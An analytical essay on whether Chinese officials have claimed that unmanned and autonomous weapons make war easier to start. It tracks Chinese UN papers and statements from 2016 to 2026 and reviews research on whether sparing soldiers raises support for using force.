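# Chinese official awareness of AI security risks and the concern that unmanned weapons make war easier to start

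## Who speaks for China on military AI, and what counts as awareness of a risk?

China's armed forces are adopting artificial intelligence, and a few Chinese officials have warned that AI weapons could make war easier to start. Chinese diplomats made this point publicly in a 2016 paper to a UN arms-control conference, and a 2019 American report includes a similar private remark by an official. Readers disagree about whether such statements reflect real worry inside the Chinese state or are a talking point aimed at the United States.

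The warning rests on the idea that a government deciding whether to use force considers the human and political consequences of its own dead and wounded. If machines replace its soldiers, it expects fewer casualties. If nothing else changes, this lowers the threshold for war, the point at which the government decides that force is worth using, and it chooses force more readily.

### Unmanned, remotely operated and autonomous weapons

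An unmanned system is a vehicle or weapon with no person aboard, such as a crewless boat that hunts for sea mines, whether a sailor ashore or its own software steers it. A remotely operated system is steered by a person. The crew of an American MQ-9 Reaper drone, for example, sit in a ground station, possibly on another continent, and decide when to fire. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An early example is the Israeli Harpy. Soldiers launch it towards an area, where it circles until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into the radar.

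UN documents call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, but definitions differ on borderline cases. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), includes any weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Retaining human control of weapons systems* (2018) uses a narrower definition that includes only weapons without "meaningful human control". Under that definition, a weapon that homes in on objects a commander has already identified may not count, as long as the commander controls the attack as a whole.

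These distinctions matter less to the casualty argument than one might expect, because it depends on where the soldiers are, not on who picks the target. The Reaper is not autonomous at all, yet its crew are about as far from danger as anyone in a war can be. Autonomy lets unmanned weapons replace more soldiers, since remotely operated ones are limited by their need for an operator and a radio link that the enemy can jam. An automatic gun on a crewed warship, by contrast, may pick its own targets, but the sailors are still on the ship. The casualty argument is therefore strictly about unmanned systems, and a state that objects to autonomous weapons on this ground has the same reason to object to ordinary drones.

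### The CCW

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members meet in Geneva. They held three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016, and a more formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts, first met in 2017. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots recorded that panels at the informal meetings covered the effect of these weapons on the threshold for armed conflict. The idea was therefore already on the Geneva agenda when Chinese diplomats included it in their 2016 paper, which makes the paper weaker evidence that the worry began in Beijing.

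The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and others stopped the parties from opening negotiations on a binding treaty in November 2026, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported such talks or were open to them. The parties instead gave the expert group two more years to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The consensus rule lets a government warn about a weapon without committing itself to anything, while keeping a veto over the final text.

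### Intelligentized warfare

The Chinese military calls the kind of war it expects "intelligentized warfare", in which AI is used throughout weapons, command and logistics. Lee (2023) traces the idea through official texts in *Overtaking on the Curve?*, a study of Chinese defence AI. These texts describe armies as having first mechanised, then "informatized" (built themselves around networks and data), and now starting to intelligentize. Xi Jinping endorsed the goal of intelligentizing in his reports to two successive Party congresses.

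Drones are only one part of intelligentized warfare. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, treats modern war as a contest between whole systems of sensors, commanders and weapons. Chinese theorists expect AI to help considerably with information tasks such as early warning, advising commanders and allocating resources. The side that decides faster could then strike many parts of the enemy's system at once and paralyse it. Much of this was still theory when Lee wrote. A 2021 survey of Chinese state media that Lee cites found that the PLA had not reached an official view even of AI's fundamental attributes. Because the term is so broad, a Chinese officer who writes about the dangers of intelligentized warfare may be thinking of a command system that moves too fast for its commanders, rather than of casualties.

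### Who decides and who speaks

The Communist Party controls the PLA and its weapons through the Central Military Commission. Xi chairs the commission and is also the Party's general secretary and China's head of state. The commission appoints senior officers directly, and Lee infers that the top leader's views govern, at least nominally, how the PLA develops and uses AI. Xi's purges left the commission with only one other member, General Zhang Shengmin, whom the Party promoted to its Politburo in October 2026, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

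The State Council, China's cabinet, is outside this chain of command. Li's *Key Points of China's New Defence White Paper* calls it widely known that the PLA under the Party, not the State Council, controls defence policy. The foreign ministry is part of the State Council. Its arms-control department prepares China's positions for Geneva and its diplomats deliver them, but none of them can tell the PLA what to build. The Ministry of National Defense deals with foreign militaries and briefs the press, but it does not command troops. The officials who warn about autonomous weapons at the UN therefore work in a separate hierarchy from those who order weapons, and the two hierarchies join only near the top.

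The PLA's academies, chiefly the Academy of Military Sciences and the National Defense University, rank further down and write the textbooks from which officers learn. State-linked think tanks and university scholars advise officials, meet foreigners and publish under their own names. The leadership listens to some of them but not to many others, and outsiders struggle to tell which. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Chinese Academic Publications*, Wuthnow, Ji and Gilroy (2021) offered a procedure for finding the scholars with observable influence on policy, when foreign analysts were losing direct access to them.

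### What each kind of text can prove

According to Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, the authority of an official comment depends on its issuer's place in the hierarchy (cited in The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?*, 2017). Applied to military AI, this rule gives roughly the following order, from highest authority to lowest.

| Kind of text | Who stands behind it | What it is good evidence of |
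|---|---|---|
| Top leader's report or speech; Central Military Commission order | The people who command the PLA | Priorities that the whole system must follow |
| Government white paper | The State Council, the defence ministry and the Central Military Commission | The position that the party-state has agreed to present |
| UN working paper; foreign ministry statement | The foreign ministry, in China's name | What China would defend before other states on that date |
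| PLA textbook with an editorial committee | A PLA academy | What officers learn |
| Signed article by an officer or scholar | The author, with an editor's consent | A view that the authorities tolerate |
| Private remark to a foreigner | The speaker | What one person believed, or wanted a foreigner to hear |

This order reflects the sources' official standing, not their relevance. A textbook ranks below a UN working paper but is a better guide to how Chinese officers would fight.

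White papers need the most care, because analysts describe them in ways that seem to conflict. CNA (2013), an American research organisation, reported that party-state organs fully vet defence white papers and that the papers represent the whole government, not only the military. According to Beijing Review's *Serving Peace and Justice* (2019), a researcher from the PLA's Academy of Military Science helped write the 2019 edition. Yet USCC's *Highlights from China's New Defense White Paper*, which a commission advising the US Congress published on the 2015 edition, describes these papers as mainly a public relations tool. Chang, in a commentary on the same edition, adds that they have no binding legal force and do not direct the PLA's force planning. These descriptions can all be true. A warning in a white paper shows that the generals allowed it to be published, but not that they plan around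 it.

Successive white papers also show when a subject first appears. Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* compares the arms-control white papers of 1995, 2005 and 2025 and finds that only the latest has a chapter on security governance in "emerging fields" such as AI and outer space. This is decent evidence that AI had reached the official arms-control agenda by 2025, but not of how much officials worried about it.

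A UN working paper is harder to disown than a speech, because it stays in the conference record under the country's name. But it is also a negotiating document. A government that fears falling behind in a technology has a reason to call that technology dangerous whether or not it believes so, and readers cannot tell from the text whether it does.

The authority of a PLA book depends on who wrote it. Mattis, in *Observations on PLA Studies*, recommends CNA's guidelines, under which an authoritative book is likely to have principal editors and an editorial committee and to have been coordinated across the relevant PLA departments. A book by one named officer usually lacks these features. The benchmark is the *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook that the two main academies have issued in six editions over four decades. Morris (2026), in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, considers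 the 2013 edition the most authoritative available and finds that the 2020 edition mostly recycles earlier thinking.

Newspapers are the source that most often misleads foreigners. An editorial in *People's Daily* speaks for the Party's Central Committee. Articles in the same paper under the pen name "Zhong Sheng" rank lower. Michael Swaine, an American specialist, at first called them quasi-authoritative but later moved them to the upper end of the non-authoritative category. *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid that Western headlines often quote as the voice of China, has no real authority in Miller's view. Signed articles are still useful evidence. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss told The China Project that they mark the bounds of acceptable debate, and that a story's later disappearance shows its author went too far. An officer's published warning about AI is therefore evidence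 that a Chinese officer is allowed to say such a thing in print.

Beijing vets its leaders' words before its own media carry them, but a private remark to a foreigner has passed no such check. The speaker may be more candid than in public, or may be telling a guest what the guest would like to hear. The foreigner's report of the remark also depends on their notes and translation. If the report doesn't name the speaker, readers cannot judge how much authority the remark carries.

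### What open sources leave out

The supply of Chinese military texts is shrinking. Morris reports that in February 2025 China's internet regulator banned the online publication of undisclosed military information, including weapons tests and units' combat capabilities. The PLA had earlier cut off foreign access to its air force and navy newspapers, and seems to have done the same with *China Military Science*, one of its two most authoritative journals. The latest defence white paper dates from 2019. Censorship shapes civilian media too. Leaked instructions, which are hard to authenticate, sometimes order outlets to carry only copy from Xinhua, the state news agency, on a sensitive subject. Identical stories published under such an order are not evidence of what Chinese editors think.

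Translation also introduces errors. The official English text of the 2015 defence white paper uses "smart" for the Chinese word that specialists now translate as "intelligentized", so a search for "intelligentized" would miss it. Machine translation has made English versions easy to obtain, but Morris argues that a person must still weigh the author and the institution and separate doctrine from speculation.

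Xinhua's *China issues white paper on national defense in new era* (2019) says the white paper is meant to help the international community understand China's defence, and Jamestown Foundation's *The 2013 Defense White Paper in Perspective* calls foreign readers the main target of the English translations. This doesn't make the contents false, but it is a reason to compare them with Chinese-language material. Where the two differ, testimony in FPRI's *Hearing on China's Narratives Regarding National Security Policy* (2011) suggests asking what the authorities hope to achieve by the difference.

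Foreign analysts often guess when information is missing, and their guesses tend to make China look more aggressive. Morris describes war games in which American colleagues playing China proposed attacking civilians, or even launching a nuclear first strike, early in a conflict, contrary to both the historical record and the PLA's own textbooks.

### Four levels of awareness

To say that China "is aware" of a risk can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

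1. Someone in the system voices the risk. One signed article or one private remark is enough to establish this.
2. An official text adopts it. The warning appears in a white paper, a UN working paper or a leader's speech, and so has the state's name on it.
3. Policy responds to it. The authorities issue a rule, fund a safeguard or accept a limit, and they give the risk as a reason.
4. Conduct changes because of it. The PLA builds, deploys or uses its weapons differently from how it otherwise would have.

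The levels need not come in order. Diplomats can adopt a warning because it is useful in talks in Geneva, even if no Chinese officer has ever voiced it. The fourth level is by far the hardest to establish because it requires showing that concern about the risk caused the action. The PLA might keep a human operator in charge of an armed drone because it fears wars becoming easier to start, or because it distrusts buggy software. The evidence at each level must also concern the same risk. A rule against AI accidents doesn't show that anyone accepts the casualty argument.

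Silence is weak evidence at the third and fourth levels, where the relevant documents are the least likely to be public. In November 2020 the Central Military Commission issued trial guidelines on joint operations, citing the faster development of unmanned weapons as one reason. Morris notes that the PLA has yet to release the full text, so outsiders cannot tell whether the guidelines restrict when a commander may send drones against another country's forces.

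## What have Chinese officials said about AI making war easier to start?

Chinese diplomats submitted their December 2016 paper to the Fifth Review Conference of the CCW, a treaty whose members hold such a conference every five years. By the end of 2021, China's main paper on military AI no longer included the 2016 warning about war becoming easier to start. Chinese officials now mostly name other dangers, such as miscalculation, arms races, weapons that escape human control and other countries' pursuit of "hegemony".

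### The sentence of December 2016

China's *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016) warns in the third of its four points that developing lethal autonomous weapons, as well as using them, "will lower the threshold and cost of war", and that wars will then break out more easily and more often. The paper states this confidently, with "will" rather than "may", but gives no example and almost no reasoning. The only explanation in the sentence is that the weapons are "a hi-tech product". The warning was a forecast, since the paper begins by noting that states had no agreed definition of such weapons and that most states denied that any existed.

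The diplomats did not explain what they meant by "cost". They may have meant money, since a crewless boat can be cheaper than a crewed one, or soldiers' lives, or the anger at home when soldiers die. The casualty argument works only if "cost" includes lives, which the paper never mentions. It mentions soldiers once, where the diplomats doubt that the weapons can tell soldiers from civilians. The diplomats also list a lower threshold and a lower cost as two effects of the weapons, whereas in the casualty argument the lower cost lowers the threshold.

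The preceding sentence best supports reading the word to include human lives. In it, the diplomats call autonomous weapons especially suited to very dangerous missions, in places under threat from nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. A machine on such a mission replaces a person who might have died. Yet the diplomats present this as a merit of the weapons and don't connect it to the warning that follows. Readers who already know the casualty argument will easily see it here, but others could take the warning as a complaint about cheap weapons.

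Nothing that China asked for in the paper depends on its warning that the weapons make war easier to start, and a government could do all of it and still go to war more often. The diplomats supported a binding protocol on the use of autonomous weapons for legal reasons: the weapons might not distinguish civilians from soldiers, could not judge whether an attack was proportionate, and would make it hard to hold anyone accountable. These concerns fall under international humanitarian law, which governs how armies may fight, regardless of who started the war or how easily. Right after the warning, the diplomats called on states to use the weapons cautiously and above all not to use them indiscriminately against civilians.

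The CCW's scope may partly explain the gap. The convention restricts weapons because of the harm they do on the battlefield and has no rules about when a state may use force, so diplomats who worried about the number of wars had no obvious remedy to propose there. Still, a single sentence without an argument or a proposal is weak evidence of a settled concern, even under China's name.

### What an official told Gregory Allen

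In *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), the American analyst Gregory Allen recalls one Chinese official who was concerned that AI "will lower the threshold of military action". The report, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, draws on four trips Allen made to China in the second half of 2018. He met foreign ministry officials, heads of military AI research organisations, think-tank experts and company executives.

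Allen quotes only those seven words. The rest of the sentence is in his own voice and says that states may be more willing to attack each other with AI systems because they run no risk of casualties. He is most likely summarising a reason the official gave, since the explanation directly follows the quotation. But he could have supplied it himself, because any Western specialist would have known the casualty argument by 2018. The 2016 paper mentions a lower threshold but not casualties, and the 2019 report mentions casualties only in Allen's words, so neither text contains a Chinese official's own words linking the two.

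The official's wording also differs slightly from the diplomats'. They had written about war, while he spoke of "military action", which can be as small as one strike on one ship. He also spoke of AI in general rather than autonomous weapons. He may have been thinking of a clash between drones over a disputed reef rather than an invasion.

The remark shows that at least one person in the Chinese system said this to a foreigner in 2018. It doesn't show his rank or whether his colleagues agreed, and Allen himself warns that any generalisation about China's leadership is "essentially guaranteed to oversimplify". The most important missing detail is the speaker's affiliation. Allen was describing meetings with both diplomats and PLA think-tank scholars, so the speaker could have been either. If he worked at the foreign ministry, he may have been repeating its 2016 line, and the paper and the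 remark would then count as one piece of evidence. If he came from a PLA research institute, the idea had a supporter in the part of the state that will use the weapons, which would be more interesting.

Allen offers the remark as an example of a broader view he heard from many Chinese officials, that AI threatens international security. Fu Ying, then vice-chair of the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature, expressed that view publicly in July 2018, when she told a large conference that countries should cooperate to head off the threat from AI. The popularity of the broader view doesn't show that many officials believe unmanned weapons make war easier to start, a claim Allen attributes to one man. He reports more generally that "Chinese officials" were concerned that AI systems would make misperception and unintended escalation more likely, because states had no clear norms for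 using them. A handful of conversations is weak evidence of how common each concern is, but more of Allen's hosts raised the risk of accidental war than the risk that a government would choose war because it had become easier.

### From the 2018 paper to "a tool to start a war"

China had submitted another paper on autonomous weapons in April 2018, a few months before Allen's trips. In *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, compared it with the 2016 paper. The lines she quotes closely echo the earlier text, including the concern about telling soldiers from civilians and the appeal to states to refrain from indiscriminate use against civilians. None of them is about the threshold for war, but she quotes too little of the paper to rule out that it repeated the 2016 sentence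 on the subject. China may well have kept that sentence, because the quoted lines came directly after it in 2016. However, Kania also found that the 2018 paper left out the earlier support for a binding protocol, so China was clearly willing to cut parts of the 2016 text.

The quotations do include a newer worry, that weapons could break away from human control and kill indiscriminately. The drafters recommended human-machine interaction to prevent this. They also insisted that the talks not prejudge anything in a way that might impede AI development. Kania raised the possibility that China's aim in Geneva was to pressure the United States and other democracies, whose armed forces have to care more about public opinion. A warning that robots make war too easy would serve that aim well.

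In September 2020 China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, told the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, that some countries were pushing AI and other new technologies into large-scale military use to gain an advantage (Li 2020, *中国裁军大使李松在日内瓦裁谈会9月8日全会上的发言*). One of four consequences he listed was that this "adds new conflict risks" (增加新的冲突风险). This is close to the 2016 paper's claim but much vaguer. New risks of conflict could arise because governments think they have little to lose from war, or equally because they misread each other's machines, and Li did not say which he meant. He was also talking about cyber, space and biological technologies. A few web searches for the Chinese phrase 降低战争门槛 ("lower the threshold of war") found no later official use, though such searches miss much of what officials say.

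On 13 December 2021, Li presented a broader paper to the CCW's Sixth Review Conference. Xinhua (2021) quoted him as calling it China's first proposal to regulate the military applications of AI. The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021) covers strategy, law, technology, research and international cooperation, but does not include the claim that AI makes war easier to start. Under strategic security, the ministry asked countries, "especially major countries", not to seek absolute military advantage and to prevent miscalculation, loss of trust and escalation. It also called for people to be able to suspend a weapon at any time, and warned against proliferation, misuse and premature use of technologies that might have serious consequences.

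The ministry's closest statement to the 2016 warning came in 2021, under military policy. It wrote that countries, while developing advanced weapons for legitimate defence, must never use military AI as "a tool to start a war" or to pursue hegemony. The diplomats in 2016 had described how the weapons would affect any country that owned them, including China, whereas the 2021 statement is a rule about intentions, which treats governments that mean harm as the source of danger.

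A government could sincerely accept the 2021 rule and still be subject to the 2016 mechanism. Suppose a state has a quarrel with its neighbour over an island. Its leaders would keep talking if they expected to lose a few hundred sailors on crewed ships, but with crewless boats they expect to lose none, so they decide to act. The rule will not stop them, because they will think of this as defending their territory, as governments nearly always do, and not as using AI to start a war.

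An analyst writing in Asia Times likened the 2021 line to China's "no first use" policy on nuclear arms, a promise not to be the first to use them. The comparison is loose. A no-first-use promise forbids a particular act that outsiders can observe, whereas the 2021 line depends on agreement about who started the war. The 2021 line also leaves a state free to be the first to use an AI weapon once a war is under way. The analyst also pointed out that most current military AI helps people decide, simulate or aim, and that such tools do not usually start wars by themselves, although a fully autonomous system could misfire. That comment is about accidents, as is most of the 2021 paper, in its way.

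### Fewer casualties as a benefit

China's next paper, *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which the delegation submitted to the Group of Governmental Experts, also omits the warning. It says that military AI should protect civilians on the battlefield, prevent unintended conflicts from escalating, and reduce "combatant casualties". It also describes the purpose of autonomy as making operations less dependent on people and improving survivability in battle.

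In 2022, Chinese diplomats listed lower casualties as a humanitarian improvement, although the casualty argument is that lower casualties make war easier to start. Their position is in tension with the 2016 sentence, at least if "cost" in that sentence includes soldiers' lives.

The two views are compatible. One is about how many people die in a given war and the other is about how many wars there are, and total deaths depend on both. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a war between two countries kills 10,000 soldiers and 10,000 civilians. If unmanned weapons cut the soldiers' deaths to 4,000 and leave civilian deaths unchanged, the next such war kills 14,000 people instead of 20,000. The weapons save lives overall as long as wars become less than about 1.4 times as frequent (20,000 divided by 14,000). Beyond that point total deaths rise, and all the extra civilian deaths come from the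 additional wars. The Chinese papers contain no figures for either effect, so they don't show which was thought larger.

The diplomats' phrase "combatant casualties" could cover the losses of both armies, for instance if precise weapons knock out vehicles and spare the crews. The casualty argument, however, assumes that only a government's own losses hold it back from war. A weapon that spared enemy soldiers but left one's own at risk would fit the 2022 paper's wording without lowering the threshold for war. Unmanned weapons, by contrast, protect the side that owns them.

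A Chinese official who wanted to hold both views would need something other than the fear of casualties to restrain governments from starting wars. The 2021 rule against using AI to start a war could be read as that restraint. This is the most charitable way to reconcile the papers, but it is an outsider's interpretation. Nothing in the 2022 paper suggests that fewer casualties might also bring a danger.

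The 2022 paper also leaves little room for a warning that autonomous weapons make war easier to start. It judges these weapons by what they do to people on the battlefield, and describes the worst kind as one that kills indiscriminately and cannot be stopped. It states that a highly autonomous drone used only for reconnaissance raises no humanitarian concern, because it takes no part in killing. By the reasoning of the 2016 paper, even that drone could make war easier to start, since a government that can look across a border without risking a pilot may look more often and get into more fights. The third point of the 2016 paper praises the use of machines on dangerous missions immediately before its warning about the threshold for war, and does not reconcile the two. The 2022 paper mentions the benefit but omits the warning.

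### What officials have said since

In November 2023, Wu Qian, the spokesman for China's Ministry of National Defense, answered a question about possible limits on military AI. The ministry's *国防部:共同规范发展人工智能军事应用* (2023) records that he spoke of security risks, the misuse of AI weapons and the need to keep them permanently under human control. He also objected to countries using an advantage in AI to harm the sovereignty and territorial security of others.

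Two UN requests then gave China a chance to repeat its 2016 warning. The General Assembly asked all states for their views on autonomous weapons, including their effects on security, and the Secretary-General published the replies in July 2024. According to his summary in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), "several States" held that the weapons could lower the threshold for using force and make conflicts more frequent. Some also listed a lower risk of military casualties for the user as a cause of escalation. Costa Rica, for example, wrote that the weapons make it possible to wage war without human soldiers and could provoke armed conflict. The summary also lists less risk to defence personnel as a benefit, so the tension in China's papers is present in the wider debate too.

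The body of China's own reply does not repeat the 2016 paper's claim that autonomous weapons make war easier to start. Chinese diplomats instead wanted states to prevent a new arms race, and they opposed using the weapons to pursue "absolute military superiority and hegemony". They also returned to the legal doubts of 2016, asking again whether such weapons can distinguish between targets and make proportionate decisions. In 2016 China had said outright that the weapons could not make proportionate decisions, but eight years later its diplomats treated this as an open question.

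The second UN request concerned military AI as a whole and its effect on international peace and security. *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists misunderstandings, miscalculation, an arms race and proliferation as risks. The ministry also reworded the rule about starting wars to say that AI must not become a tool for "launching an invasion". In English at least, this is narrower than the 2021 wording, and governments seldom call their own wars invasions.

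China's statements to the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, make similar points more briefly. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2024) warns that countries might misuse or weaponise AI. The ministry's *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) refers to "huge risks" from military AI, but the specific harms it names are indiscriminate killing and malicious use. China's *Working paper* (2025) for the CCW's members says that military AI should help to maintain peace and minimise collateral casualties.

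That working paper bears the date 27 November 2025. On the same day the government released China's State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), the white paper that stands highest in authority among all these texts. Its section on military AI opens with recent regional wars and mentions drone swarms, intelligent weapons and AI-assisted systems. If the drafters had wanted to write that unmanned weapons tempt governments into war, this was the place. They wrote instead about new "geopolitical uncertainties", arms races, proliferation and the need for human control to prevent unauthorised actions. They added that people "rather than weapons" should decide the outcome of a war, which is a statement about who wins wars and not about who dares to start them. (They also denied that China is in an AI arms race.)

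In recent years, the remark closest to the old warning came from Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman. On 11 March 2026 a reporter asked him about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of American companies' AI and about the American military's use of AI against Venezuela and Iran. In his reply, published in China's Ministry of National Defense's *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, he objected to letting AI unduly influence war decisions and giving algorithms power over life and death. He argued that this erodes the restraints of ethics and responsibility in war. AFP's *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world* (2026) led with his warning of a future like the one in the film *The Terminator*.

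Jiang's remark is related to the 2016 sentence, since weakening a restraint on war presumably makes war easier. But the restraints he named are moral and legal, and he didn't mention casualties. His phrase "war decisions" (战争决策) is also ambiguous. It can mean the decision to go to war or the decisions commanders make once it has begun, and his reference to algorithms with power over life and death suggests the battlefield. He was also answering a question about the United States, and he meant his answer as a criticism of it.

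Three months later, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that military AI had become "an irreversible trend", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). He then spoke about its responsible use.

The table sets the main texts side by side.

| Date | Text | Threshold claim? | Other dangers in it |
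|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2016 | China's paper to the Fifth Review Conference | Yes | Indiscriminate killing, unclear accountability |
| Apr 2018 | China's second paper, as Kania quotes it | Uncertain | Indiscriminate killing, loss of human control |
| Sep 2020 | Li's speech to the Conference on Disarmament | No, but "new conflict risks" | Strategic instability, harm to human survival |
| Dec 2021 | Position paper by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | No, but AI must never be "a tool to start a war" | Miscalculation, escalation, arms race, proliferation |
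| Aug 2022 | China's paper to the Group of Governmental Experts | No; fewer combatant casualties are a benefit | Unintended escalation, weapons that nobody can stop |
| Jul 2024 | China's reply in the United Nations report | Not in the body of the reply | Arms race, hegemony, doubtful legality |
| Oct 2024 | First Committee statement by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | No | Misuse and weaponisation |
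| Apr 2025 | Submission by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | No, but AI must not serve an invasion | Miscalculation, arms race, proliferation |
| Oct 2025 | First Committee statement by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | No | Indiscriminate killing, malicious use |
| Nov 2025 | China's working paper to the CCW's members | No | Collateral casualties |
| Nov 2025 | White paper by China's State Council Information Office, military AI section | No | Arms race, unauthorised actions, proliferation |

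### Why the claim may have disappeared

These texts are not independent of each other, so the column of noes is less damning than it looks. Chinese diplomats reuse approved language, and since December 2021 they have mostly reused one paper. They cite it in the 2022 working paper, the 2024 reply, the 2025 submission and the white paper, where phrases such as "prudent and responsible" recur. In November 2025, they gave examples of China's position papers on AI and mentioned the one from 2021 and another on ethics, but not the one from 2016. The 2021 paper left out the threshold claim, and putting it back would have taken a deliberate decision, so the silence since then is better counted as one repeated choice than as eight separate ones.

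None of the texts contains a reason for leaving out the claim that unmanned weapons make war easier to start. A change of subject might partly explain its absence from the 2021 paper, which covers all military AI, including software that advises commanders and replaces no soldier at the front. A warning about unmanned weapons fitted that paper less well. But the 2022 paper and the 2024 reply are specifically about autonomous weapons, and the claim is missing from them too.

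A more persuasive explanation is that the change in language was convenient. The 2016 sentence applies to every state that owns such weapons, and its reasoning also covers ordinary drones, so a government with unmanned forces has some reason to stop saying it. The language that replaced it is easier to direct at another country. The white paper's opening chapter accuses "a certain country" of seeking "absolute strategic superiority". It says this country has been leaving arms-control agreements and has stationed intermediate-range missiles in the Asia-Pacific, which can only mean the United States. So when Chinese diplomats urge states not to seek absolute advantage through AI, their audience knows they mean the United States.

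It is also possible that officials came to view unmanned weapons more favorably, as the 2022 line on casualties suggests, or that the 2016 sentence was one drafter's idea and no senior official cared much about it. China has not withdrawn the sentence, and other states can still quote it in Geneva to argue that autonomous weapons make war more likely.

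## Does removing soldiers from danger make war more likely?

The Chinese diplomats who warned in 2016 that autonomous weapons would make wars break out more easily gave almost no reasoning. Scholars have argued the point at more length, mostly about drones. Their argument has three premises:

1. Governments hold back from using force partly because they expect some of their own soldiers to die.
2. Unmanned weapons reduce the number of deaths they expect.
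3. When this restraint weakens, governments use force more often.

The argument depends on how much danger leaders expect, even if they misjudge it. Researchers at UNIDIR (2023), the UN's institute for disarmament research, wrote that armed drones may make it politically easier to use force by creating the impression of lower risk. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) applies the argument to autonomous weapons and adds that the problem gets worse as the weapons improve, even if they kill fewer civilians. Better software may enable these weapons to tell soldiers from civilians, but it would not address the concern that they make war more likely.

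"Using force more often" can mean three things: starting wars; making small attacks or incursions, such as firing a single missile or sending aircraft into a neighbour's airspace; or escalating by hitting back hard after an incident. The evidence is different for each, and the same weapon could make small attacks more common and escalation rarer.

### Do casualties restrain governments?

Researchers disagree about how much casualties affect public opinion on war. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites studies in which casualties reduced support for leaders who had backed a war, and others in which people cared more about the war's aims and chances of success than about casualties.

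Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, tested whether Americans are more willing to support an attack that puts no Americans at risk. They recruited more than 3,000 people online and gave each one of 12 mock news stories about a planned American attack in Yemen. The attack used drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops, and its purpose was to hit terrorists, punish a state for threatening oil shipments, stop mass killings, or save a government from its internal enemies. The drone stories stated that no American personnel would be at risk. About 300 people read each story. Because the stories were assigned at random, differences in people's answers should come from the stories themselves.

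Readers expected the fewest casualties from drones and the most from ground troops. They supported drone attacks more than ground attacks for all four purposes, and more than attacks by piloted aircraft for every purpose except stopping mass killings. But the differences were small. The gap in support between drone and ground attacks was about as large as the gap between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones could tip a nearly evenly divided public towards war but would not make an unpopular war popular.

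Even this small effect may not come from sparing soldiers. Participants who learn that the president has chosen drones may infer something about the conflict, for instance that the area is very dangerous for troops. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, therefore ran three more experiments in which they led participants to believe that the weather had determined the choice. Participants then supported drone attacks and ground attacks equally. The result is more persuasive because Walsh was checking his own earlier work.

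The weather experiments undermine much of the best evidence that drones increase public support for using force. They are less informative about a real war, where people see funerals on television, because participants only read one paragraph about Yemen. They also don't test leaders, who may want to avoid losing soldiers regardless of public opinion. Lin-Greenberg cites research in which American presidents and security officials were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft.

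Russia's war in Ukraine is hard to reconcile with the first premise. Russia began the full-scale invasion in 2022 with armoured columns and airborne troops, and has kept fighting despite enormous losses. *The Domestic Political Economy of War* (2026), a study of Russian elections and polls, finds that support for Vladimir Putin rose sharply in provinces with larger ethnic Russian populations, both after the 2014 annexation of Crimea and after the 2022 invasion. The deaths fell unevenly across the population. A government can apparently lose many soldiers with tolerable political damage if most of the dead come from groups whose anger it does not fear. Such a government has less to gain politically from replacing soldiers with machines.

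### Do unmanned weapons reduce the losses that governments expect?

Unmanned weapons clearly remove soldiers from danger in a single air strike, since a drone has no pilot aboard who could die. In a whole war, it depends on whether the machines replace soldiers or fight beside them. Both armies in Ukraine use huge numbers of drones and still lose many soldiers, partly to the other side's drones. The enemy can also retaliate against targets other than the drones, such as a barracks, a port or a city.

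Unmanned weapons could replace only some of the soldiers China would need to invade Taiwan. The German Marshall Fund (2026) considers a scenario in which China invades, fights for several months and withdraws after losing roughly 100,000 personnel, a figure it assumes rather than forecasts. Chinese troops land on the island, and Taiwanese and American forces then attack the ships and aircraft bringing supplies and reinforcements. Crewless boats could carry some of those supplies, and drones could do much of the bombing, but China would still need soldiers to take and hold an island of some 23 million people. Unmanned weapons therefore reduce expected deaths less in an invasion than in a strike, a blockade or a clash over a reef. This makes the argument that lower expected casualties make war more likely weakest for an invasion, the war that people fear most.

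In 2026, American forces reportedly used AI to select targets in Iran, which let them strike many targets quickly. Such software may make a campaign faster, but it doesn't take the pilot out of the plane. So although the campaign is an important example of military AI, it is a poor test of whether safer soldiers mean more wars.

### Why cheaper war need not mean more war

Even if casualties restrain governments and unmanned weapons reduce casualties, it doesn't follow that there will be more wars, because the other side may give way to a stronger threat. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), gave the standard account of this problem.

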